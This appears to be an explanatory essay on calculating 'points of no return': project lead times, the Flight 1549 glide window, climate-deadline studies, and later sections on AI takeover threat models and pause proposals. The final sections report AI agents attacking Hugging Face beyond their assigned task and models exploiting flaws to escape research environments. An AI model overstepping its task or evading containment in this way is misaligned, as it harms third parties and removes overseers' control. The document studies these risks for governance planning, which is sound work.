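Each task must finish before any task that depends on it has to start. The designers could wait for the survey until January 2033, but the fundraisers need it by January 2032, so the surveyors have to start by January 2031. The five tasks take eleven years in total, but the deadline is nine years before the flood.

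The *critical path* is the longest chain of tasks, which here runs through the survey, the fundraising, the building and the testing. Finishing the design faster would not move the deadline. If the town raised the money in two years, it could start a year later, but raising it in one year would not allow a later start than that, because building would still have to wait for the design. If the council is likely to argue for two years before it pays for a survey, someone has to raise the matter by January 2029.

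### When the date is uncertain

Planners rarely know the date of a catastrophe that precisely. Suppose it is equally likely to come at any time from 5 to 15 years from now, and the remedy has a lead time of 6 years. If work starts today, there is a 10 per cent probability that the catastrophe will come before the remedy is ready. If work starts in 3 years, the remedy will be ready in year 9, and that probability rises to 40 per cent.

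In general, if *T* is the date of the catastrophe, *L* the lead time and *s* the starting date, the probability of acting too late is the probability that *T* is less than *s* + *L*. In this example, it is 10 per cent if action starts now and rises by 10 percentage points with each year of delay.

Subtracting six years from the average date, ten years from now, gives a deadline four years away, with a 50 per cent chance of being too late. A planner who accepts a risk of only 20 per cent has one year to act.

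Uncertainty about the lead time can raise the chance that it is already too late, even if the average lead time stays the same. If the remedy is equally likely to take four years or eight, that chance is 15 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if it is known to take six, because a four-year remedy would certainly be in time but an eight-year remedy would have a 30 per cent chance of failing.

A planner can also shorten the lead time before committing to the whole project. Suppose surveys and designs take two of the six years, and she completes them while she waits. Three years from now she would need only four more years, and the chance of being too late would be 20 per cent instead of 40.

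### How decision time closed a runway

On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of Canada geese soon after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all their thrust at about 3,000 feet. The pilots could try to glide back to LaGuardia or to Teterboro Airport in New Jersey, or they could land on the Hudson River. They chose the river, and everyone on board survived.

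The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later had pilots repeat the emergency in a simulator. When they turned toward an airport immediately, they landed successfully in 8 of 15 attempts. But the real crew needed time to work out how much thrust they had lost and what to do about it. In the one attempt that allowed 35 seconds for this, the pilot failed to reach the runway.

Landing on the river remained an option for longer. About a minute after the bird strike, the captain told air traffic control that they might end up in the Hudson, and he committed to landing there more than a minute later. The aircraft touched down about three and a half minutes after the strike.

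A single delayed attempt is weak evidence, but an independent calculation supports it. Atkins (2010), in *Emergency Landing Automation Aids*, used a computer program to look for a gliding path to a runway from successive points on the aircraft's actual route. It found paths to one LaGuardia runway after 4 seconds, to another after 8 and to a third after 12. After 16 seconds it found none. Atkins describes the limit as about 16 seconds after the bird strike, but she counts from the aircraft's highest point, which by the NTSB's times came about 19 seconds after the strike. The last runway therefore went out of reach between about 31 and 35 seconds after the strike, which is consistent with the failed attempt in the simulator.

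Even an immediate turn succeeded only about half the time, so there was no last point at which a pilot could turn back with a 90 per cent chance of reaching a runway. A failed attempt could also have brought the aircraft down on Manhattan. The captain testified that a turn to LaGuardia would have been "an irrevocable choice, eliminating all other options". Landing on the river was also uncertain. In 11 of 12 simulated water landings, the aircraft came down at a steeper angle than its designers had assumed when they certified it for ditching.

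The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines that were too badly damaged to recover. He was following the most suitable checklist he had, but Airbus had written it for failures above 20,000 feet, where pilots have much more time. The NTSB recommended a checklist for low altitudes and engines that could show pilots whether thrust would return. Atkins's program produced a landing path in less than a second. All three would leave pilots more of the glide for reaching a runway, though they would not make the aircraft glide any farther. The coastal town could likewise save time by agreeing now how high the sea has to rise before it pays for a barrier.

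### Calculating a deadline for the climate

Carbon dioxide (CO₂) stays in the air for a long time, so climate policy takes a long time to work. *On determining the point of no return in climate change* (van Zalinge, Feng and colleagues, 2017) gives a method for calculating when it becomes too late to start cutting emissions.

They begin with a *safe region*, the set of climates they count as acceptable. In their main calculation, these are the climates with an average surface temperature less than 2 °C above the pre-industrial level. Since nobody can predict the temperature exactly, they also choose a *tolerance probability*, the lowest acceptable chance of being in the safe region, which they usually set at 90 per cent. This probability corresponds to β in the definition of the last feasible point.

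The planner can choose from a set of *mitigation scenarios*, each a different way of reducing greenhouse gases. To find the deadline, van Zalinge and colleagues need only the most extreme scenario, because if the steepest cut is too late, the others are too. For the period before anyone acts, they use the standard scenarios RCP4.5, RCP6.0 and RCP8.5, in which the number indicates how strongly greenhouse gases heat the planet by 2100.

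A decision to cut emissions affects the concentration of CO₂ in the air only after two delays. First, new laws, technology and investment take time to start reducing emissions. Second, the concentration keeps rising for a while after emissions begin to fall, just as a bath keeps filling after someone turns the tap down but not off.

Van Zalinge and colleagues then define the point of no return in two ways:

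- It is the first year in which even the steepest cut would leave the climate outside the safe region for more than a chosen number of years.
- It is the first year in which even the steepest cut would leave the climate outside the safe region in 2100.

These definitions can give different results. If the temperature rose to 2.5 °C above the pre-industrial level in 2060 and fell to 1.9 °C by 2100, this would be a success under the second definition, despite decades of dangerous heat. It might not be under the first, depending on how many years of such heat the planner would tolerate.

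To illustrate the first definition, van Zalinge and colleagues used a very simple climate model in which people could control the concentration of CO₂ directly. Under RCP4.5, the deadline was 2071 if the climate had to stay in the safe region, 2088 if it could leave for up to 20 years, and 2116 if it could leave for up to 50. With the 20-year limit, lowering the tolerance probability from 90 to 80 per cent moved the deadline from 2088 to 2127, and raising it to 99 per cent moved it to 2058. A version of the model that could jump abruptly to a warmer state gave deadlines four to seven years earlier than one that could not.

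A realistic climate model has far too many variables for the grid method that engineers use for two cars. PlaSim, the model that van Zalinge and colleagues used next, has about 100,000. They instead used 200 simulations in which CO₂ suddenly doubled to measure how the average temperature responded year by year. From that response they could predict the effect of any other path of CO₂, by treating the path as a series of small disturbances whose effects add up. To check this approximation, they predicted the results of another 200 simulations in which CO₂ rose by 1 per cent a year. The predicted average was close, but the predicted spread was only roughly right.

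With direct control of the concentration, the deadline for having a 90 per cent chance of staying below 2 °C in 2100 was 2055 under RCP4.5. With control of emissions only, which is all people have in practice, it was 2026. Van Zalinge and colleagues attribute the difference of about 30 years to the lag between emissions and concentrations. The deadline with control of emissions only was 2029 under RCP6.0 and 2022 under RCP8.5.

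Emissions have to start falling in these years, so governments have to decide earlier. If they needed five years to turn a decision into falling emissions, they would have had to decide by 2021 to meet the 2026 date. Van Zalinge and colleagues warn against giving much weight to the exact years, because PlaSim is highly simplified and reacts too strongly to CO₂.

### How the date moves

A year later, three of the four researchers and the economist Frederick van der Ploeg produced better estimates in *The point of no return for climate action* (Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues, 2018). They based their model on simulations from several dozen climate models instead of one. The model calculates temperature from emissions in three steps.

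1. Emissions raise the concentration of CO₂. The formula for how CO₂ leaves the air implies that about 41 per cent of any amount emitted is still there a century later, and that 22 per cent never leaves.
2. The concentration determines the extra heating, which is 1.48 × 5.35 × ln(*C*/278) watts per square metre, where *C* is the concentration in parts per million and 278 is its pre-industrial value. The factor 1.48 stands in for other greenhouse gases. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of CO₂ adds the same amount of heating.
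3. The heating raises the temperature, partly within a few years and partly over centuries.

Aengenheyster and colleagues treat each climate model's simulation as an equally likely future, and add random variation to their own model until its results vary as widely as the simulations. They then run it thousands of times for the same emissions and count how often the temperature in 2100 is below the target. For a 67 per cent chance of staying below 2 °C, total emissions from 2015 onward can be at most 424 billion tonnes of carbon (about 1,550 billion tonnes of CO₂), and for a 95 per cent chance the limit is 245 billion tonnes of carbon.

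To turn this budget into a date, they have to say how fast people can cut emissions. They use the formula

*E*(*t*) = *E*₀ e^(0.01*t*) (1 − *a*)(1 − *m*) − *N*

Here *m* is the share of energy from sources that emit no CO₂, *a* is the share of the remaining emissions that power stations and factories capture and store, and *N* is the amount of CO₂ people remove from the air. Without action, emissions grow by 1 per cent a year. From the starting year, *m* rises from 14 per cent and *a* from zero, both by the same number of percentage points a year, until emissions reach zero.

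In the moderate policy, both shares rise by 2 points a year. After twenty years, *m* is 54 per cent and *a* is 40 per cent, so emissions are 0.46 × 0.60, or about 28 per cent, of what they would be if all energy came from fossil fuels without capture, down from 86 per cent at the start. Allowing for growth, emissions fall by about 60 per cent in those twenty years, and they reach zero after 43 years. In the fast policy, both shares rise by 5 points a year and emissions reach zero after about 17 years. Aengenheyster and colleagues also calculate what would happen if all emissions stopped overnight, to find the latest physically possible date to act.

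The table gives the point of no return for different targets, speeds and probabilities of success. In the last column, people also remove large amounts of CO₂ from the air later in the century.

| Target and speed of cuts | 50% | 67% | 90% | 95% | 67% with removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C, 2 points a year | 2040 | 2035 | 2026 | 2022 | 2042 |
| 2 °C, 5 points a year | 2050 | 2045 | 2036 | 2032 | 2052 |
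| 2 °C, overnight | 2056 | 2051 | 2042 | 2038 | 2058 |
| 1.5 °C, 2 points a year | 2022 | 2018 | none | none | 2026 |
| 1.5 °C, 5 points a year | 2032 | 2027 | 2020 | 2016 | 2036 |
| 1.5 °C, overnight | 2038 | 2034 | 2026 | 2022 | 2042 |

For the 2 °C target, the deadline is 2035 under the moderate policy with a 67 per cent chance of success. The fast policy moves it to 2045, and carbon removal moves it to 2042. A planner who accepts only a 5 per cent risk of failure has to start by 2022. A government that wants a 90 per cent chance of success instead of 67 can keep almost the same deadline if it can cut emissions at the faster rate.

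The dates also depend on which period counts as pre-industrial. Aengenheyster and colleagues compare temperatures with the average for 1861 to 1880. An eighteenth-century baseline would add 0.13 °C to the warming so far and, under the moderate policy, would move the deadline for an even chance of meeting the 1.5 °C target from 2022 to 2016. The researchers put the uncertainty in their dates at a few years at most, but reducing the factor that stands in for other greenhouse gases by 10 per cent moved one of their 2 °C deadlines by eight years.

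### What the model leaves out

The largest omission is politics. The model takes the speed of the cuts as an input, so it can't show whether any government would or could achieve it. In the figures Aengenheyster and colleagues use, the share of energy from sources without CO₂ emissions rose from 13.55 per cent in 2005 to 14 per cent in 2015. The moderate policy requires the worldwide share to rise more than forty times as fast for four decades. It also requires carbon capture to grow from nothing at the same rate, although the paper's summary describes the policy only as a rise in renewable energy.

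The last feasible point in the table assumes that humanity is a single actor that can choose any of these policies, but no such actor exists. A single country can do far less, and there may never have been a time when one could have kept warming below 2 °C on its own.

The model also applies the temperature target only in 2100, regardless of how hot the world becomes before then or whether warming continues afterwards. Aengenheyster and colleagues acknowledge that forbidding even temporary warming above the target would make the deadlines earlier, as would accounting more fully for other greenhouse gases.

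Oceans and forests are likely to absorb a smaller share of emissions as the world warms, but in the model they respond the same way however much people emit. The model also leaves out feedbacks that could begin at high temperatures. Both simplifications matter less for the scenarios that meet the targets, because their emissions are fairly low.

The later deadlines in the last column depend on carbon removal, an industry that barely exists. In the scenario, removal begins in 2061 and approaches about 15 billion tonnes of CO₂ a year, more than a third of what people now emit. Aengenheyster and colleagues do not account for removal's side effects or the possibility that it becomes less effective over time.

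### Where the targets stood in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 human activity had warmed the planet by 1.37 °C, and warming was increasing by about 0.27 °C a decade, according to an assessment by more than 70 scientists reported in Mail & Guardian's *Global warming hits 1.37°C as climate change accelerates, major report finds* (2026). At that rate, warming would reach 1.5 °C around 2030 and 2 °C around mid-century.

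Each year, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) compares countries' emissions with what the targets require. Its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) concluded that the world would exceed 1.5 °C of warming, very likely within the next decade. Dawn's *World will overshoot 1.5°C climate goal, UN says* (2025) quoted Anne Olhoff, the report's lead author, as saying that deep cuts could delay this, "but we can no longer totally avoid it".

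UNEP went further in October 2026, concluding that it is no longer possible to limit the overshoot of 1.5 °C to about 0.1 °C, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). In the best case UNEP examined, warming peaks at about 1.7 to 1.8 °C around mid-century and has an even chance of returning to 1.5 °C or less by 2100.

To follow that path, the world would have to cut greenhouse gas emissions from 2025 levels by 18 per cent by 2030 and 45 per cent by 2035. If countries carried out all their current pledges, emissions would fall by only 5 to 8 per cent by 2030 and 11 to 15 per cent by 2035. Under existing policies, UNEP expects warming of up to 2.8 °C by 2100.

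The 2 °C target leaves more time than the lower targets. In 2025 the Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists who track emissions, estimated how long the world could keep emitting CO₂ at the current rate and still have an even chance of meeting each target. *Studie* (2025), a report by the German news agency dts Nachrichtenagentur, gives the estimates as 4 years for 1.5 °C, 12 years for 1.7 °C and 25 years for 2 °C.

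If the world waited the full 25 years, emissions would then have to stop overnight. Suppose instead that they stay level until a starting date and then fall in a straight line to zero. During the fall, people emit half as much as they would have at the old rate. If the budget would last *R* years at the current rate and the fall takes *D* years, the latest start is *R* − *D*/2 years away. For 2 °C, counting from the start of 2026, a 40-year fall has to begin by 2031, a 30-year fall by 2036 and a 20-year fall by 2041. For 1.5 °C, emissions would have had to start falling at the start of 2026 and reach zero within eight years.

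The Global Carbon Project expects CO₂ emissions to keep rising, from 42.8 billion tonnes in 2025 to 43.3 billion in 2026, according to ZDFheute's *"Global Carbon Project": Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026). Emissions from fossil fuels fell slightly, partly because war in Iran reduced oil consumption, but fires in peatlands and forests more than offset the drop. The remaining carbon budget for limiting warming to 1.5 °C is 150 billion tonnes, or about three and a half years of emissions at the current rate.

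Some earlier deadlines have passed, and others have moved. Thomas Stocker, a Swiss climate scientist, calculated in 2013 that the 2 °C target would become unachievable after 2017 if emissions could fall by no more than 5 per cent a year. In 2018 Aengenheyster and colleagues put the deadline for the same target at 2035. They had allowed for uncertainty, described the cuts differently and used newer climate simulations, so the later date doesn't mean the danger had receded.

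Aengenheyster and colleagues calculated that the deadline for meeting the 1.5 °C target with the moderate policy and a 67 per cent chance of success was 2018. For staying below 2 °C, the deadline was 2022 for a 95 per cent chance and 2026 for a 90 per cent chance. The 2018 and 2022 deadlines passed without such a policy. The table still gives dates after 2026 for reaching 1.5 °C with faster cuts. These dates don't contradict UNEP, because Aengenheyster and colleagues consider only the temperature in 2100, and UNEP also leaves open the possibility of returning to 1.5 °C by then.

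### The dispute over climate deadlines

In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reported that, on paths that keep warming close to 1.5 °C, CO₂ emissions fall by about 45 per cent between 2010 and 2030. Activists and politicians turned this into the claim that the world had twelve years left to save itself. In a 2019 commentary in *Nature Climate Change*, Shinichiro Asayama and four colleagues called such deadlines dangerous and urged the IPCC to challenge them openly.

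The slogan made a milestone sound like the last feasible point to act. On the IPCC's pathways, emissions had to start falling almost at once to reach the 2030 level, so anyone who thought they could wait twelve years to begin was mistaken. Others might have expected a catastrophe in 2030 and stopped listening when it did not arrive. Journalists still mix up the date when warming crosses a threshold, the date when the carbon budget runs out and the latest date to start cutting emissions. These dates can be decades apart.

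The chance of meeting a target can fall gradually with delay, even though a deadline suggests a sudden drop. Aengenheyster and colleagues calculate that the moderate policy has a 95 per cent chance of keeping warming below 2 °C if it starts in 2022, 90 per cent in 2026, 67 per cent in 2035 and 50 per cent in 2040. Between 2026 and 2040, each year of delay lowers the chance by about 3 percentage points, with no sudden drop in 2035. The temperature targets aren't sharp thresholds either. Business Today's *Earth nearing climate red line*, which covers a UNEP report on exceeding 1.5 °C, explains that the planet doesn't suddenly become uninhabitable at that temperature and that the risks grow with each fraction of a degree.

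The same smooth decline is a good reason not to give up after missing a target. UNEP estimates that every five years of CO₂ emissions at the current rate add about 0.1 °C to peak warming. After the last feasible point for limiting warming to 1.5 °C has passed, there is still a later one for 1.7 °C, and then another for 1.8 °C. People who stop trying because they missed the first would give up the benefits of meeting the others. Some catastrophes, such as human extinction, have no fallback target.

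Headlines often omit this distinction. UNEP subtitled its 2026 report *The Point of Return* because it wanted to show how warming could come back down to 1.5 °C. The Indian magazine Down To Earth headlined its article *Emissions Gap Report 2026: Point of no return for the 1.5°C warming threshold* (2026). The headline of Common Dreams' *'We Must Pull Out All the Stops'* (2026) went further and called the 1.5 °C target dead. Both articles explain that a return is still possible, but someone who reads only the headlines would think nothing was left to do.

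UNEP itself has been accused of encouraging this reaction. When it published a separate report on exceeding 1.5 °C in September 2026, the research institute Climate Analytics responded with *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026). The institute complained that UNEP had described the problem at length but analysed the solutions too little and hardly mentioned phasing out fossil fuels. On this view, the mistake is to announce that a deadline has passed without explaining what people can still do.

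The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, tried to give that explanation the following month. "Overshoot is not surrender," he said in a message quoted in The Brussels Times' *'Overshoot is not surrender'* (2026), and argued that governments could still keep the overshoot small and short. He listed measures such as investing in electricity grids and cutting methane.

Van Zalinge and colleagues expect that knowing when it will be too late would help motivate emissions cuts, and Aengenheyster and colleagues hope the deadlines they calculated will add to the sense of urgency. A deadline may well spur some people and discourage others. However the public reacts, politicians and investors who plan years ahead need some idea of when a policy can no longer meet its target.

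The promise of a return to 1.5 °C can mislead people too, by making the harm from delay seem reversible. UNEP estimates that later generations would have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of CO₂ from the air this century and store it permanently, and it is uncertain whether anyone can do this on such a scale. Even if they succeed, a lower temperature in 2100 would not bring back the coral reefs or ice sheets lost before then.

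## Locating the point of no return before an AI takeover

Climate scientists can calculate deadlines because they broadly agree on how emissions raise temperatures and have long records to test their models against. Nobody has an accepted model of how AI systems could take over the world. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) finds that writers on the subject rarely explain step by step how today's systems could come to threaten humanity.

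Researchers don't agree on what the end event is. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, compared definitions of *loss of control* over AI. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers allows that control might be regained, while several other definitions describe a state with no clear way back. Stix and colleagues propose three degrees. A *deviation* does some harm, but people can contain it fairly easily. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as with human extinction. The deadline for preventing the bounded kind may come earlier than the deadline for preventing the strict kind.

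A planner without a model can still ask what people would need in order to prevent a takeover, how they might lose it, and how long they would take to use it.

### Too late while people still govern

Kokotajlo gives three examples of situations in which people still run the world but can no longer prevent a takeover.

In one scenario, a company has built an AI system that is more capable than people and can pursue goals on its own. The system is still contained, but nobody knows how to *align* it, meaning to give it the goals its developers intend. Other developers will soon build and release similar systems, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. The company can keep its own system contained, but releasing it would be the only defence against the other systems.

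It has lost the ability to stop or persuade the other developers in time. Suppose they are six months from releasing their systems. If it takes a year to learn how to align such a system and eighteen months to negotiate an agreement, the alignment work had to start six months ago and the negotiations a year ago. The last feasible point has passed, although nothing has gone wrong yet.

In another example, many AI systems, none very powerful, are spread throughout the economy and speeding up its growth. Their abilities are improving much faster than the methods for making them safe. The systems earn so much money that politicians can't slow their development or keep them out of positions of power. People have lost the political means to act, even if engineers could still switch everything off. Kokotajlo imagines them wishing they had done more safety research or built a political movement when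 there was less opposition.

The last example could happen with even less capable AI. In it, systems that are good at persuasion and little else have made public debate so tribal that governments and AI developers no longer listen to warnings. The factions with the most data and money have the best persuasion tools, and their ideas take up everyone's attention. Alternatively, the people trying to reduce the risk may have fallen out with one another or become worse at judging what is true. Either way, they have lost the ability to form a sound judgement and get others to act on it.

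The persuasion example is probably the weakest of the three, because societies have recovered from periods of intense propaganda. Damage to public reasoning would mark a point of no return only if it lasted until dangerous systems arrived. But it would also be the hardest of the three to notice, since tests of AI capabilities would show nothing alarming except in persuasion.

Kokotajlo wrote these examples in 2020 to illustrate what could happen, and gave no probabilities. In all three, someone could still physically cut the power to a data centre. The point of no return passes because too few people would agree to do it in time.

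### Before anyone trains a dangerous system

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that governments should act before developers train dangerous systems. They think developers are on course to build *superintelligence*, AI that substantially surpasses people in every strategically relevant activity, without being able to control it. Because researchers can't inspect such a system's motives, developers could not establish that it was safe once it existed. Barnett and Scher therefore favour a *Halt*, a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI, which might last decades while researchers solve the problem.

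They acknowledge that there isn't enough political will for a Halt. Their main request is an *Off Switch*, the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects everywhere if governments decide to. Governments would have to know where the specialised chips are and what developers are doing with them. They would have to stop thieves from copying a model's *weights*, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. They would also need a way to enforce the rules, and enough shared understanding of the danger to use the Off Switch.

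The Off Switch has an earlier deadline than the Halt. If a dangerous system is five years away and the Off Switch takes three years to build, governments must start building within two years, even if they don't expect to use it until the fifth. If they wait for a consensus that arrives in the fourth year, the Off Switch won't be ready in time.

Barnett and Scher compare this strategy with three others. In a *US National Project*, the American government races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide. Under a *Light-Touch* approach, private companies continue with little interference. Under a *Threat of Sabotage*, countries hold back one another's AI projects by threatening to damage them. They rate the risks as follows:

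| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement. The medium rating for lock-in reflects a weakness of the Off Switch, since a government could abuse its power to shut down AI projects for authoritarian ends. Barnett and Scher also admit that a Halt is not a complete strategy, because it gains time without determining what people will do with it. Someone would also have to decide in advance which training runs are dangerous, and a limit set too low would stop harmless work while one set too high would allow dangerous runs.

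### Before AI systems do the research

Another possible last point is the moment when AI systems can build their successors without human help. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a January 2026 essay quoted by Lockwood that this might be only one or two years away. People limit how fast research goes as long as it depends on them. Without that limit, new generations of AI might arrive faster than anyone could test them or write laws about them.

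In November 2026 Amodei proposed a legal limit on the pace of AI development, described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.

Even if a model could produce its successor overnight, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait on itself, which would allow 26. The rule would not limit how much more capable each generation was than the last, so companies might respond by building fewer generations with larger gains in capability.

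Kokotajlo has also described a much later decision. He is the lead author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario for how AI might develop, with two endings. In one, developers race on and lose control, while in the other they pause at the last minute to solve the alignment problem. In September 2025 he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that the pause ending was a "terrifying path" and not one to aim for.

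By the earlier definition, that decision is the last feasible point only for a planner who will accept a low chance of success. A planner who wants a 90 per cent chance would have to act much earlier, if she could reach 90 per cent at all. Kokotajlo gave humanity only a 25 to 30 per cent chance of achieving the future he hopes for, in which countries coordinate and can check that others are keeping their agreements.

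He also worries about secrecy. At present it matters little if a company keeps a breakthrough to itself for six months. But if a company fully automated its research, the public might not find out until six months later, when its systems had already advanced far beyond what outsiders knew about. Outsiders could lose their last chance to intervene during those months without knowing they had it.

### Before the chips and methods spread

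Barnett and Scher argue that a coordinated pause becomes harder to arrange as more groups become able to do advanced AI research. If each developer independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping to a pause, the chance that all of them do is about 86 per cent with three developers and 21 per cent with thirty.

For now, training the most advanced models takes many thousands of specialised chips, so there are few such projects and they are hard to hide. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare the chips to uranium, which governments track to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. If developers learned to train dangerous models with far fewer chips, tracking chips would no longer be enough. A model could also spread through theft, without anyone deciding to release it. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that security staff at AI companies assume the Chinese Communist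 Party has probably penetrated their systems already and could take anything it really wanted.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that voluntary pauses by industry can change the race between countries, and look to deterrence instead. A state that tried to dominate the world through AI would face sabotage by its rivals, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on its data centres. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe the leading AI powers are already in this position.

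Barnett and Scher point out that the threat works only while rivals can detect and sabotage a project faster than it can gain a decisive advantage. If detection takes four months, sabotage takes one, and the project needs eight, the rival has three months to spare. If automated research cuts the eight months to four, the project will succeed before the rival can stop it, so the last feasible point for sabotage comes before the project starts.

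Sabotage also requires a project's security to be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough to let rival states in. If a company protects its weights better, theft becomes less likely, but other countries may also find it harder to see or disrupt a dangerous project. Even successful sabotage might only delay the project, and could start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves expect that a bid for dominance could tempt rivals to strike before their chance disappears.

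### Before society depends on the systems

Stix and colleagues pay more attention to what people allow AI systems to do. A model that drafts emails for someone to check can do less damage than the same model with a bank account, access to a company's servers and permission to act alone. They argue that economic and strategic pressure will probably lead people to give capable systems more and more access, until society reaches a *state of vulnerability*. AI systems would then have, or be able to get, enough resources and permissions to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggered it.

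The trigger might be a misaligned system or an ordinary malfunction, so solving the alignment problem would not completely remove the danger. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend giving each system only the permissions it needs, testing it for the setting where people will use it, and preparing emergency plans.

Reaching the state of vulnerability would not be a point of no return. Stix and colleagues think people could still prevent a catastrophe for as long as they kept up the monitoring and other safeguards. But society would then depend on constant effort to stay safe, and the last chance to avoid that dependence is before large-scale deployment.

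They consider it highly likely that society will eventually face a threat of losing control. This does little to help a planner estimate when, because even a small annual risk is likely to materialise eventually. A danger with a 1 per cent chance of occurring each year has about a 63 per cent chance of occurring within a century, but only about a 10 per cent chance within a decade.

Waiting until public release to act may also be too late. In 2026 OpenAI's systems got past security measures while the company was still testing or training them. Amodei's proposed law would require risk assessments when companies start training a new model, when they start using it internally, and when they release it.

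### When there is no single date

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described *gradual disempowerment*, a path by which people lose control without any AI system seizing it. Governments need people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. This gives ordinary people some influence over both. If AI systems took over most of this work, institutions would have less reason to serve people, and people would have less power to make them do so.

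Each step could look sensible. A company lets an AI system choose its suppliers because the system gets better prices, and a ministry lets one assess benefit claims because it makes fewer mistakes. By the time people object to the overall result, nobody may know how to run the company or the ministry without the systems.

Kokotajlo allows for this possibility too, and says that a gradual loss of control may have begun years ago. Chin models sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, while Stix and colleagues leave disempowerment out of their classification because it is so uncertain. A planner who takes disempowerment seriously can set a threshold, as with any continuous decline, but may find it more useful to look at individual decisions. Before handing over a task, an institution can arrange to keep enough trained staff to take it back.

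### The view that no takeover is coming

In AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise of this search. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies but posed no risk of taking control of them. They think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. Researchers may improve AI methods quickly, but companies take longer to build useful applications, and people and institutions take longer still to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades. In their view, people and organisations will mostly stay in control, and controlling AI systems will become a growing part of many jobs.

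If they are right, preparations for an early deadline would be wasted and could do harm. They warn that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, with likely harms such as inequality, drastic measures to control superintelligence would make matters much worse. They would rather reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. They describe their account as the median outcome, not a certainty, and haven't put probabilities on it. Some people who fear a takeover also allow for slower progress. Kokotajlo, for example, gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI would reach a long plateau.

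The security incidents of 2026 can support either side. AI systems did harmful things that nobody had asked them to do, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a tool under its owner's control. But the incidents might reflect careless security, and the companies stopped the systems and repaired the flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is weakest if a dangerous system could act before anyone had adopted it, because slow adoption would offer little protection.

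### Who could stop what in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack went beyond the task OpenAI had set them. In September one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then paused training and internal use of its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it resumed on 1 October, 11 days later.

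While its frontier training was paused, OpenAI set teams of agents to look for ways out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, improved its monitoring and barred internet access during training, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports.

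A company can therefore stop its own most advanced work quickly, without anyone's permission. But OpenAI also decided alone when to resume, and announced it only on 23 October, 22 days after resuming. A rival that had promised to pause for as long as OpenAI did might have stayed paused three weeks too long. Pausing for 11 days to fix known security problems is also much easier than pausing for a year to solve a research problem.

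Amodei had asked for something closer to a year. In an essay on 12 September, he argued that "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to improve alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan, in which AI companies would first give outside evaluators much the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would later seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei acknowledged that some agreements between companies would raise legal problems and need government support.

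Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the leaders of the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The US and Chinese governments, which mattered most, did not endorse it. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

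On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better alignment and better protection for its weights, and that no incident had caused the delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic will wait longer if its safety measures are still inadequate in January. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, though smaller-scale research continues.

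Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. One company can therefore gain little time by pausing alone. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week pause would use up half of it, and a year's pause would leave it nine months behind. If all the American companies stopped together, Chinese developers would catch up in 6 to 12 months, so even complete agreement among the Americans would provide at most a year, the shorter end of Amodei's year or two.

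This calculation assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their present pace, but they might slow down if they rely partly on copying American models. Amodei also wants tighter chip export controls and better protection against theft, either of which might widen the gap.

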